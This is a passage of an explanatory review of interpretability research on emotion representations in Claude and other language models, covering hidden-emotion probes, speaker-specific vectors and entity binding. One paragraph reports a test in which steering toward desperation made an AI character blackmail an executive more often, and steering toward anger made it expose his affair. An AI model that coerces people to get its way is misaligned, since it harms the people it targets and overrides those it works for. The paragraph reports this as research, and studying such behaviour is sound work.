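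The same uncertainty arises in two other cases. When a user asked whether it was safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" vector was active while Claude listed risks such as heart attack and stroke, though the answer was informative rather than fearful. When Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that develops a drive for self-preservation, the "guilty" vector was active throughout. It is unclear whether the guilt belongs to the fictional AI, to Claude as the writer, or to neither. Both cases fit Peiris's suggestion that the vectors partly track kinds of situation.

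They also expose a weakness in the idea of an operative emotion. If the "terrified" score is high, we can say that the danger was operative. If "happy" had been high instead, we could have said the same of the user's good mood. The idea is testable only if we predict which emotion matters at a given token before looking at the scores. The eight prompts come closer to this, because the researchers chose them expecting a difference between the user and the Assistant.

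### Emotions that a speaker hides

If a model kept a lasting record of each character's emotion, the record should persist when the character hides that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record in dialogues where a preamble states a speaker's real emotion and the speaker then displays a different one. In their example, Cameron has lost a third promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague will do well in the role.

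They paired each of 15 real emotions with each of the 14 others as the displayed emotion. With 100 dialogues per pair, this gave 21,000 in total. They then computed a vector for each real emotion from the speaker's turns, much as they had done with the stories.

The new vector for anger was most active where a speaker said things like "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in circumstances that would make most people angry. It had very low cosine similarity with the story-based "angry" vector. The researchers call the new vectors emotion deflection vectors, because they respond to an emotion that the context implies but the speaker doesn't express. They do not record lasting emotion. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people seldom hide happiness and have no standard way of doing so.

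The design of the dialogues helps explain this outcome, because the real emotion always differed from the displayed one. Every dialogue about anger was therefore about concealed anger, so averaging could not separate the anger from the concealment, just as it can't separate anger from its target when every angry story has the same kind of target.

A deflection vector also represents more than the emotion on display. The anger deflection vector resembles the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt", which are plausible substitutes for open anger. But when the researchers removed from the deflection vectors nearly everything the story vectors could account for, what remained had about 80% of the original length and still promoted words for the hidden emotion. The activations therefore carry information about which emotion a speaker is hiding, at least while the speaker is deflecting.

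Steering mostly supported this interpretation. In one scenario, David's grandmother has died and Alice offers to help. Without steering, David said he felt lost. With the sadness deflection vector added, he said he was fine and just needed to be alone. When the researchers instead subtracted the story-based "sad" vector, he became cheerful and said he was excited. In a scenario where David is frightened, steering toward fear deflection made him insist that he was a man and not afraid of anything. The anger example fits less well. With steering toward anger deflection, David said his wife's infidelity had left him "just so hurt". He expressed a different painful emotion instead of anger, but he didn't deny being upset.

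Deflection vectors are also active in Claude's own replies. When users insulted Claude, the anger deflection vector was active on its calm response, but the story-based "angry" vector was not. When users described cruelty to other people, anger deflection stayed low, which the researchers attribute to Claude not suppressing its negative response. Deflection vectors were also active on some strongly positive prompts, for which the researchers have no firm explanation.

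The blackmail test provides some evidence that Claude is not secretly angry at rude users. Steering with "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the blackmail rate in one scenario from 22% to 72%, whereas steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect. The researchers argue that a vector for real internal anger should have increased blackmail. This argument is weaker because the story-based "angry" vector, which represents open anger, increased blackmail only at low strength. At high strength, Alex exposed the executive's affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to blackmail him with.

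### A probe for every token

Sofroniew and colleagues next tried to find a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token of their turns, whether or not the emotion was relevant there. They combined the hidden-emotion dialogues with four other kinds of text. In each, a preamble stated how the speaker felt. They trained a logistic regression classifier, a linear probe that converts its scores into probabilities, to pick the right emotion out of 15, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

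| What the speaker does after the preamble | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story whose characters have another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else who has another emotion | 82.6% |

The probe does well even when the speaker is discussing somebody else's feelings, so it may be detecting the lasting, person-specific record that the story vectors lack. Oddly, though, it does worse when the speaker expresses the emotion openly than when they conceal it. This suggests that something other than the emotion may have contributed to the probe's performance.

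In the neutral condition, the researchers took existing neutral dialogues and had a model write only the preamble, so the speaker's emotion did not affect the words of the dialogue. In the other conditions, a model wrote the whole text. Although it was told to hide the emotion completely, its knowledge of the emotion could have affected the wording in ways that a probe can detect. If so, the 38.6%, which is still almost six times the chance level, is the better estimate of what the activations carry over from the preamble alone.

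Even this may not specifically represent the speaker's emotion. The preamble always attributes the emotion it names to the speaker, so a probe could succeed by detecting which emotion is named, without any information about who feels it. A useful control would be a preamble that gives the two speakers different emotions, so that the probe would have to match each emotion to the right speaker.

The probe also failed on a large collection of natural documents. Its scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training texts. The preamble would be one such quirk, since few natural documents open with a statement of how someone feels.

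Hollowell applied both checks to the story-based vectors in Gemma 2 27B. The highest-scoring passages fit the emotions, and all 171 vectors scored higher on their own stories than on natural text, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations of the natural-text scores. The gap was widest for "playful", at 3.86, and below 1.2 for general distress words such as "upset" and "hurt". High scores on the training stories are expected, as Hollowell points out, and Gemma is a different model from Claude. But the results show that story vectors can pass the kind of checks that the mixed probe failed.

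One of the checks, however, is less fair to a probe for lasting emotion. Such a probe should score high on everything a grieving character says, even an order for coffee, which would also show no discernible emotion when read on its own. A fair judgment would require reading far enough back to find out what had happened to the character. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against the probe than the unemotional passages.

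### No lasting state, or one that the probes miss

Zhang and Zhong found that the emotion of a user's message remained detectable in a model's activations hundreds of tokens into its reply, which might suggest that a lasting state exists. They had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B write replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional messages, and trained a small neural network to identify the message's emotion from the activation at a single token of the reply and that token's position. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner.

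These replies mostly did not echo the user's emotion. When the user was angry, Qwen3-4B sounded angry in only 18% of cases. But a model answering an angry user will often keep up a calming or explanatory tone, which Zhang and Zhong suggest as the reason for the long persistence. The activations may therefore reflect the kind of reply that angry users get, without separately recording the user's anger. Testing a classifier on the text of the reply alone would help to distinguish these possibilities. The labels are also noisy, since a language model assigned them. In the paper's example of a "sad" message, the writer calls something beautiful and tells the reader "you're amazing!!"

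There is no good evidence yet of a direction that represents one character's emotion at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude only that either the model has no such lasting state or it stores the state in a form their probes could not find. The emotion might depend on a nonlinear pattern or a combination of several directions, or it might be stored in the keys and values that attention uses.

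Keys and values are further lists of numbers that the model computes from each token's activation. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and copies information from their values. Suppose Anna is furious at the start of a story, a page about the weather follows, and then she answers the phone. The model can store information about her anger in the keys and values at "furious" and retrieve it when she speaks. The activations during the page about the weather need not contain that information, so a probe might find nothing there. Hollowell makes the same point about the Gemma replication, which examined only activations and could not have detected this kind of storage.

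The idea that the model retrieves an emotion when needed fits most of the results above. It would explain how the word "hard" affects a later description of a party, and why the emotional tone changes so abruptly between the user's full stop and the Assistant's colon. It also fits a test on two named people, in which the vector for a person's emotion became more active again when the text referred back to that person. An apparently steady mood over a long conversation could then be the same emotion retrieved many times. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but a model that can retrieve the news at any moment has less need for a state that persists in between.

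The experiments on natural text and hidden emotions count mainly against one simple version of a lasting state, a single linear direction that is active throughout a character's turns. A lasting state could still exist in another form. One way to test for retrieval would be to block attention from Anna's phone call to the earlier passage about her anger. If she then answered calmly, the model had been relying on information stored in that passage. If she still sounded furious, information about her anger must have reached the call by some other route, such as the activations on the page in between.

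## Separate directions for the present speaker and the other speaker

When an angry user writes to Claude, a good reply takes the anger into account without sounding angry. To write that reply, the model needs information about both the user's emotion and the emotion its own character should express. The story-based vectors mostly track the character's emotion. In one conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user wrote excitedly about getting to talk to an AI, and Claude answered warmly. The "happy" vector was active on both messages, but the "calm" vector was active only on the reply and on the colon just before it. The example doesn't show whether or where the model retains information about the user's excitement while it writes Claude's calmer answer.

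### Dialogues with two independent emotions

To look for a representation of the other speaker's emotion, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, using the same 100 topics as the stories. The prompt gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. The person always spoke first, and the dialogue ran for 6 to 10 exchanges. The model had to make both emotions clear through word choice and tone, without using the emotion words or their synonyms. The researchers then relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", as in Claude's real conversations.

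Random assignment matters because the emotions of two people in a conversation usually depend on each other. Angry customers tend to get apologies, so an average over replies to them in ordinary customer-service chats would mix a lot of apology with whatever representation the model has of the customer's anger. With 171 emotions for each speaker, there are 29,241 possible pairs, and random assignment makes an angry person as likely to be paired with a bored or triumphant assistant as with a sorry one.

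Each dialogue contains two sets of tokens, the Human's and the Assistant's, and the researchers could group the dialogues by either speaker's emotion. This gives four vectors for every emotion:

| | Averaged over the Human's tokens | Averaged over the Assistant's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Grouped by the Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

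The "angry" vector in the top right cell, for example, comes from averaging the activations on the Assistant's turns in dialogues where the Human is angry.

The decomposition used earlier for stories shows what these averages contain. Let p be the emotion of the participant whose turn the model is processing, and o the emotion of the other participant. The average activation on that turn is

h = m + P(p) + O(o) + PO(p, o) + r

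where P and O are the contributions of the two emotions, PO is their interaction, and m and r have the same meaning as before. As with balanced stories, the other terms cancel if p and o are independent. Grouping by p then leaves P(p), and grouping by o leaves O(o). The two kinds of vector can therefore differ in any way the model makes them differ. Nothing in the method forces them apart or together. The cancelled PO terms could include something interesting, such as a pattern for being angry with a frightened person, but these vectors can't reveal it.

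The two roles are still asymmetric because the Assistant has not yet spoken when the model processes the Human's opening message. At that point, the model can only predict the Assistant's emotion. This should slightly weaken the other-speaker vectors from the Human's tokens, since one turn in every dialogue contributes little to them.

### Directions that follow the role

The two present-speaker vectors for each emotion are highly similar. For example, the vector for the Human's anger on the Human's turns has nearly the same direction as the vector for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns. The two other-speaker vectors are also highly similar to each other. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion are nearly orthogonal, even when the researchers computed both from the same tokens. The hypothesis about conversational role predicted this result.

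The other-speaker vectors are nearly orthogonal to the present-speaker vectors, but they agree between the Human's turns and the Assistant's, which would not happen if they were just noise. They also have an orderly structure. Sofroniew and colleagues compared all 171 emotions with each other within each set and found much the same pattern of similarities for present-speaker, other-speaker and story vectors.

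Two sets of emotion vectors can have the same internal pattern and still be at right angles to each other. For example, in four dimensions, the present speaker's anger could be (1, 0, 0, 0) and irritation (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), while the other speaker's anger is (0, 0, 1, 0) and irritation is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Anger and irritation have a cosine similarity of 0.6 within each set, but every vector in one set is at right angles to every vector in the other. A linear readout could then recover both participants' emotions from a single activation. Claude's vectors are less cleanly separated, because some other-speaker vectors overlap with present-speaker vectors for different emotions.

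The story vectors are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. This makes sense if the model treats the character in focus in a story much as it treats whoever is talking in a dialogue. On twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, scores from the story and present-speaker vectors agreed with a mean R² of 0.66 (R² is the share of variation in one that the other accounts for). "Calm" and "loving" agreed much less, which the researchers suggest may be because people express them differently in dialogue and in stories. Across 6,300 transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, the mean correlation was 0.65, which corresponds to an R² of only about 0.42, so the two sets are related but not interchangeable.

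### Looking for a direction reserved for the Assistant

The agreement between the Human's and the Assistant's vectors is evidence against Claude having a special representation of the Assistant's emotions, even though its developers train it to play that one character. But Claude may treat conversations labelled "Human" and "Assistant" differently from others, and apply the same scheme to both participants only in those conversations.

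To check, the researchers replaced the labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and extracted the vectors again, once from the plain transcripts and once with each dialogue presented as a story that the Assistant tells at a user's request. Both versions produced vectors highly similar to the originals, with the same division between the present speaker and the other speaker.

In the storytelling version, every line of the dialogue is part of the Assistant's turn, whoever speaks it. The division between the two sets of directions still followed the speakers inside the story, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the markers that open a user's or an assistant's turn. The original stories also gave nearly the same vectors when the researchers presented them as the Assistant's replies.

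If the Assistant's anger had a substantial direction of its own, the vector from its turns should have changed when its label became "Person 2". This argument has two gaps. The researchers changed the names but not the words, and the model may still treat a "Person 2" who talks like an AI assistant as one. The method also subtracts the mean over all emotions, which removes any component that is present whenever the Assistant speaks, whatever it feels. The model could therefore have a general marker for the Assistant that combines with a shared direction for anger.

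Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out that the model has Assistant-specific representations they failed to find. They also note that their vectors come from synthetic texts, not from Claude's own conversations. They attribute the shared directions to the model's early training on text by all kinds of people, which gives the model no privileged first-person view.

Zare calls the two sets of representations "relationally indexed" because they depend on a person's position relative to the current turn. But Zare argues that reuse across speakers is only one kind of generality. Philosophers who set standards for representations in language models ask for a scheme that works across subject matters, and reuse across speakers shows only that the scheme works for different roles. A direction for the other speaker's anger might work in quarrels about inheritance and fail in quarrels about code.

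### Steering the reply to "Hi, Claude"

Different directions could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers steered up to 50 tokens of Claude's reply to the message "Hi, Claude." For each emotion, they used two vectors from the Assistant's tokens, one representing the Assistant's own emotion and the other representing the Human's.

| Emotion | Reply with the present-speaker vector | Reply with the other-speaker vector |
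|---|---|---|
| Angry | Repeats a garbled question about what it is going to do | Apologises for the inconvenience and starts to say it didn't mean to |
| Afraid | Doesn't know what to do or whom to tell, and begs for help | Tells the user that they are safe and should look around |
| Nervous | Can't decide whether to say anything | Tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Sad | Describes, in broken grammar, being tired of feeling so much | Asks how the user can endure that kind of pain |
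| Desperate | Has to reach its sick son's school at once | Offers help, then tells the user to refuse its instructions |
| Loving | Tells the user they deserve love and care | Misses a woman who once held it close |
| Calm | Offers, confusedly, to address a matter | Gushes about people who say they are "just friends" |
| Surprised | Puzzles over a strange email address | Welcomes the user to a luxury car dealership |

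When the user had written only a greeting, adding the vector for the Assistant's own fear produced a plea for help, and adding the vector for the Human's fear produced reassurance. If the other-speaker vector were a weaker copy of the present-speaker one, it should have produced a milder plea.

Sofroniew and colleagues print twelve other-speaker outputs. The four for anger, fear, nervousness and sadness clearly address someone who has the emotion. The "proud" and "desperate" outputs partly do. In the "proud" output, Claude asks how an interview went and remarks that the user seems to be doing well. The "happy" output is a thrilled greeting, which could be a response to a happy user or just an expression of happiness. The "loving" output is about an absent woman, not a loving user, though the researchers read it as compassion with a tinge of sadness and gratitude.

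The remaining four are hard to interpret. "Guilty" turned the reply into something like the instructions for a text adventure game, and "inspired" produced a muddled recommendation of books about writing. "Calm" and "surprised" led to the gushing and the car dealership. Some present-speaker outputs are also hard to interpret. The "proud" one is a list of phrases from a technology brochure, and the "angry" one isn't recognizably angry.

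Part of the strangeness may come from the set-up, because even without steering, Claude greeted the user and then invented the user's next message, a request for help with a riddle. Steering can also push activations outside the range in which the model works properly. The experiment has only one published output per vector and no ratings by independent readers, so it shows that some other-speaker vectors can produce suitable responses, but not how reliably they do so. Random directions of the same length would be a useful comparison, since apologies and reassurance are common in an assistant's replies and some random directions might produce them too.

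### The other person's feeling or one's own reaction

The apology has two possible explanations. The other-speaker "angry" vector might represent the user's anger, from which the rest of the model infers that an apology is appropriate. Or it might represent the Assistant's own readiness to apologise, which arises when a user is angry.

Sofroniew and colleagues took the other-speaker vectors for six emotions that had shown clear effects in steering and looked for the present-speaker vectors closest to each one. The numbers are cosine similarities.

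| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest present-speaker vectors |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332, regretful 0.305, nervous 0.302, self-conscious 0.298 |
| Afraid | Valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219, defiant 0.217, trapped 0.205, afraid 0.205 |
| Nervous | Impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315, irritated 0.301, annoyed 0.281, exasperated 0.266, weary 0.257 |
| Proud | Amazed 0.293, surprised 0.293, thankful 0.271, grateful 0.249, astonished 0.236, pleased 0.208 |
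| Loving | Grief-stricken 0.297, heartbroken 0.261, overwhelmed 0.230, sad 0.217, worried 0.212, tormented 0.212 |
| Happy | Astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291, horrified 0.270, surprised 0.246, shocked 0.237, amused 0.205 |

Several rows look like reactions to the other person's emotion. Someone facing an angry person may feel sorry or guilty, and someone facing a frightened person may become protective. The row for fear also includes "afraid" and "trapped", which the researchers interpret as possible emotional contagion, where one person starts to feel what another feels.

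But the present-speaker emotions closest to an other-speaker vector do not always match how Claude reacts when steered with it. Steering with the "nervous" other-speaker vector made Claude reassuring, although the closest present-speaker emotions are impatience and irritation. Steering with the "happy" one made Claude thrilled, although disgust and horror are among the closest.

The similarities are also modest. A cosine of 0.355 means that "sorry" accounts for about 13% of the squared length of the other-speaker "angry" vector (0.355² ≈ 0.126). Several neighbours together could account for more, but they overlap, so their shares can't simply be added. The top few of 171 values will also tend to be fairly high even if the vectors are only loosely related. Repeating the search after shuffling the emotion labels would show how large the top values are by chance.

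The orderly structure of the other-speaker vectors favours the first explanation, that they represent the other person's feeling. A person may respond with comfort to either fear or sadness in someone else. If the vectors represented only this reaction, fear and sadness should lie much closer together in the other-speaker set than in the present-speaker set, and the overall patterns of similarity should differ. But the patterns are highly consistent across the two sets. It seems most likely that each vector mainly identifies the other person's emotion and also contains some of the response to it. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise suggest that the vectors may encode, or at least influence, the present speaker's reaction.

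A more direct test, which the researchers do not report, would use a character who reacts unusually to anger. Suppose Claude is writing the lines of a villain who enjoys making people angry, and a researcher adds the other-speaker "angry" vector. The villain should gloat if the vector represents the victim's anger, but become contrite if it represents a readiness to apologise. Another unreported test would remove from the vector everything that the present-speaker vectors can account for, as the researchers did with the deflection vectors, and steer with what is left. If this still produced an apology, the "sorry" direction could not be the cause.

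The overlap also matters when using these directions to monitor a model. If the activation on Claude's turn contains the direction for the user's anger at unit length, that alone will add 0.355 to the readout for Claude's own "sorry", so a moderately high reading would not show that the reply is apologetic.

### Arousal and valence across speakers

To find out whether the reactions follow a general rule, the researchers had Claude rate all 171 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal.

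For each emotion e in the other speaker, they then averaged the arousal of the present-speaker emotions, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. Apart from a scaling factor, this estimate of the arousal of the response is

R(e) = Σ cos(o(e), p(f)) · A(f)

where o(e) is the other-speaker vector, p(f) is the present-speaker vector for emotion f, A(f) is the arousal rating of f, and the sum runs over all f. They computed the same quantity for valence.

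For arousal, the correlation between the other speaker's emotion and the estimated response was −0.47, so a more agitated speaker tended to go with a calmer response, and vice versa. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a kind of regulation, in which one speaker balances the other's excitement or gloom. The gushing reply to a "calm" other speaker fits this pattern, although the reply is incoherent. However, the correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variance, so many emotions must depart from the pattern.

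The correlation for valence was 0.07, but a correlation can be near zero because opposite tendencies cancel out. Amusement in one speaker goes with pleasant emotions in the other, while love goes with grief and worry.

The analysis compares fixed vectors, as the researchers acknowledge, so it does not show that the model regulates anything while it runs. One could test for regulation by steering the user's turn toward greater arousal, without changing its words, and measuring whether the reply becomes calmer.

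### How the synthetic dialogues could create the pattern

The researchers also warn that their dialogues may have introduced some of these relationships. They assigned the emotions at random, but the model writing the dialogues may have followed the instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair. If told to write a triumphant assistant talking to an angry human, for example, it might have written an apologetic assistant instead. The emotions in the text would then be correlated even though the assigned emotions were independent.

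The earlier formula for unbalanced stories shows the effect. Let q(f|e) be the share of dialogues in which the present speaker actually expresses emotion f when the other speaker has emotion e, and let q̄(f) be its average over all e. The other-speaker vector becomes

o(e) = O(e) + Σ [q(f|e) − q̄(f)] P(f) + I(e)

where I(e) is what remains of the interactions. If assistants sound sorry more often with angry humans than with others, some of the present-speaker "sorry" direction ends up in the other-speaker "angry" vector.

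If O(angry) and P(sorry) are equally long and at right angles, and we ignore the other terms, apologetic replies would have to be 38 percentage points more common with angry humans than on average to produce a cosine of 0.355. That seems like a large imbalance for a writer with explicit instructions. But a speaker's own emotion probably affects the activations on their turn more than the other person's does. If P(sorry) were three times as long as O(angry), an excess of about 13 points would be enough. Guilty, docile and regretful replies would contribute too, because their directions presumably overlap with "sorry".

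Rating the emotions in the finished dialogues would show how large the imbalance is, and the researchers could then reweight the dialogues to remove it. They argue that a bias would still be informative, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues and its habits may reflect the emotional responses it expects. This argument reasonably defends the arousal result as a fact about Claude's expectations. It helps less in deciding whether the other-speaker vector itself contains a reaction, since the reaction could have come entirely from the text of the dialogues.

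### Anger with no fixed target

The dialogues separate the subjects of two emotions, as long as each subject is a speaker. They do not separate the targets, because the prompt assigns an emotion to the person, an emotion to the AI and a topic to both, but never specifies whom or what either emotion is directed at.

One topic is "A chef receives a harsh review from a food critic". If the prompt makes the human angry, the human could be a chef who is furious with the critic, or could get angry at the AI for defending the review. An angry AI could be annoyed with the chef, or angry at the critic on the chef's behalf. All the dialogues with an angry human go into the same averages, whatever the target, so neither the resulting vector nor the story-based one can show whether the model represents targets.

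The apology in response to "Hi, Claude" does not establish that the model represents the user as angry at Claude. People usually apologise to someone who is angry at them, but customer-service staff also apologise for late parcels they did not handle. In the steered reply, Claude says it understands that the user is upset about "the situation", which makes the situation the target of the anger, or at least the cause. The prompt also mentions nobody except the user and Claude, so it offers no third party, such as a landlord or critic, as a possible target.

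If the vector represents only the other person's feeling, it could be the same for anger at the listener and anger at a critic. The model could store the target elsewhere, such as in the keys and values at the critic's name. If the vector also contains the listener's reaction, the target should matter more, because anger at the listener calls for an apology, while anger at a critic calls for sympathy or shared outrage. The closest neighbours of the other-speaker "angry" vector are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", and neither "sympathetic" nor "indignant" is among the top six. Perhaps many of the angry humans in the dialogues were angry at the AI, or perhaps Claude writes AI characters who apologise whoever is at fault. Sorting the existing dialogues by target would be an easy first step toward finding out.

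### Evidence from other models

The replications described earlier repeat the story-based extraction but not the comparison of speakers. The original researchers released no code, so van der Ben and colleagues had to reconstruct even the story-based method from its description.

The separation may vary between models. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger open model, story-based scores at the Assistant's position correlate with the user's emotion at 0.63, compared with 0.11 in Claude. Llama may separate the participants less sharply, or its planned replies may mirror the user's mood more than Claude's do, in which case the same two sets of directions could still exist. Distinguishing these cases would require vectors from dialogues in which the participants' emotions are independent.

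The closest comparable result from a wider range of models is in *The Pain Axis*, which found a direction that responds to both first-person and third-person pain, but more strongly to the speaker's own. Claude instead has two nearly orthogonal directions for the present speaker and the other speaker. These results don't conflict, because a sentence about someone else's pain need not involve a second speaker.

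## How a feeling is tied to a named person

A model that retrieves emotions as needed, instead of keeping a lasting record of each character's state, still has to retrieve the right character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 16 short scenarios. Each gives two people different emotions, then refers to both people again in another statement. In one, "her" refers to a friend who is calm.

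At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onward. At later references to a person, the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" doesn't convey calm, so the calm must have come from the earlier text. If the model had only recalled which emotions the passage contained, both vectors should have risen.

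This is evidence of binding, the link by which a model keeps a property attached to the right person, but only for the person who feels the emotion. It doesn't cover targets, because the sentences don't include any. "Anna is angry but Ben is afraid" doesn't specify whom Anna is angry at or what Ben fears. The test also has only two people, so the model could succeed by matching the first person with the first emotion. The researchers measured the vectors but did not alter the link to see whether the model relied on it.

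### Why adding two emotion vectors loses the pairing

Suppose anger is the direction (1, 0) and fear is (0, 1). If a model represented "Anna is angry but Ben is afraid" by adding the two, it would get (1, 1), the same result as for "Anna is afraid but Ben is angry." Adding directions for the names wouldn't distinguish the sentences either, since both add up to Anna + Ben + anger + fear.

One way to record who feels which emotion is to multiply the vector for each person by the vector for that person's emotion. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. In a simple example, Anna and anger are each (1, 0), and Ben and fear are each (0, 1). The scheme multiplies every number for the person by every number for the emotion, then adds the results for the two pairs. The resulting list has places for Anna–anger, Anna–fear,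 Ben–anger and Ben–fear, in that order. It is (1, 0, 0, 1) when Anna is angry and Ben is afraid, and (0, 1, 1, 0) when their emotions are swapped. The list preserves the pairing, but it needs a place for every combination of person and emotion.

The other remedy is to keep the emotions at separate tokens and give each one a tag that matches its owner. Let Anna's tag be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1):

| Token | Emotion | Tag |
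|---|---|---|
| "angry" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "afraid" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

When the text mentions Anna again, the model can use her tag as a query. The query's dot product with the tag at "angry" is 1 and with the tag at "afraid" is 0. Attention turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If the model first multiplies the scores by 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the retrieved emotion is (0.993, 0.007), which is almost pure anger. In the swapped sentence, "afraid" has Anna's tag, so the same query retrieves fear.

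The tags link each emotion to a person only while the tokens stay separate. Adding the table's two rows gives (1, 1) for the emotions and (1, 1) for the tags, and the swapped sentence gives the same totals. Averaging activations over a whole story, as researchers do to extract emotion vectors, therefore erases this kind of pairing even if the model represents it at every token.

### Tags and how attention uses them

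There is good evidence that models use tags of this kind for other properties. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the open model LLaMA-30B short texts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each lives in. They proposed that the model adds a "binding ID" vector to each name and each country:

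name activation = f(name) + b(k)

country activation = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, f and g represent the name and the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with the same k as Bob's name.

If this is right, switching the tags should switch the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then used it to switch the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Switching the tags on the names had the same effect, and switching them on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

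Tags from some other tasks also work on the capitals task. In texts with three pairs, tags from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own tags and about 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with longer, biographical attributes did much worse, at 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so we can't assume that emotions have tags just because countries do.

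If they do, a model could process "Anna is angry but Ben is afraid" and a later sentence about Anna as follows:

1. At "Anna", the model adds a tag for the first person.
2. At "angry", attention copies that tag, so the activation there contains both anger and Anna's tag.
3. The model does the same for Ben and "afraid".
4. At a later "Anna" or "she", attention finds the earlier mention and copies its tag.
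5. In a later layer, attention uses the tag to find "angry" and fetches the anger.

The fifth step needs the result of the fourth, which would explain why the right emotion appears only in later layers when the text returns to a person. At the word "angry", the model has nothing to retrieve, so the vector can be high from the first layers. This timing is some evidence for the proposed steps, but it isn't decisive, because most effects of context on the emotion vectors appear in later layers.

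Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a similar sequence in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model uses a pattern the researchers call a lookback. It makes two copies of a tag, then leaves one (the "address") beside the information it may need and puts the other (the "pointer") where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the information (the "payload").

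To separate the pointer from the payload, the researchers replaced activations in one story with activations from another. In the first story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In the second, the correct answer was tea, which came first. When they copied the final token's activation from the second story into the first at a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories. At those layers, the activation encoded something like "the first drink", which was beer in the first story. The researchers used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment.

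The same stage may occur when a model retrieves an emotion. When Anna is mentioned again, the activation could briefly contain a pointer to her emotion but not yet the anger itself. The activation would score low on an emotion vector at that point, even though the model had already identified whose emotion to retrieve.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that would suit the two-person scenarios. The intervention subtracts the average vector for one tag at the query and adds the average for the other, using names that were not used to compute the averages. At a later "Anna", a researcher could replace Anna's tag with Ben's and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the "afraid" vector then rose instead of the "angry" vector, this would show that the tag selects the emotion.

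### Order, names and pointers

With two people, the tag "first" and the tag "Anna" come to the same thing. Longer lists can tell them apart, and they show that models use more than order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as who loves pie. They distinguished three ways to find the answer:

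- The positional mechanism uses the place of the pair in the list, such as second.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find what the text pairs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because an activation can't contain information from later tokens. In "Anna is angry", the name comes before the emotion, so the model can use the lexical mechanism to answer a question about how Anna feels. To answer "Who is angry?", the model must first find "angry" and get a pointer from there to Anna.

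The researchers built pairs of texts in which each of the three mechanisms would lead to a different answer, then copied the activation at the last token from one text to the other. In lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and often pointed to neighbouring pairs. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's predicted answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, lower than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50).

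Two later papers support parts of this account. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found, in the small model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, that the positional mechanism works at the edges of a list but degrades in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate components for order and word identity in the query and key vectors that attention compares.

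This means a model that matches emotions to the right person when there are two people may fail in a novel with twenty. It might give a character from the middle of a long list the emotion of whoever came just before or after. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the pairs. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the very first pair. The 16 scenarios refer back to each person almost immediately, so they don't test whether an emotion stays tied to the right person over a chapter.

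### One's own beliefs and other people's

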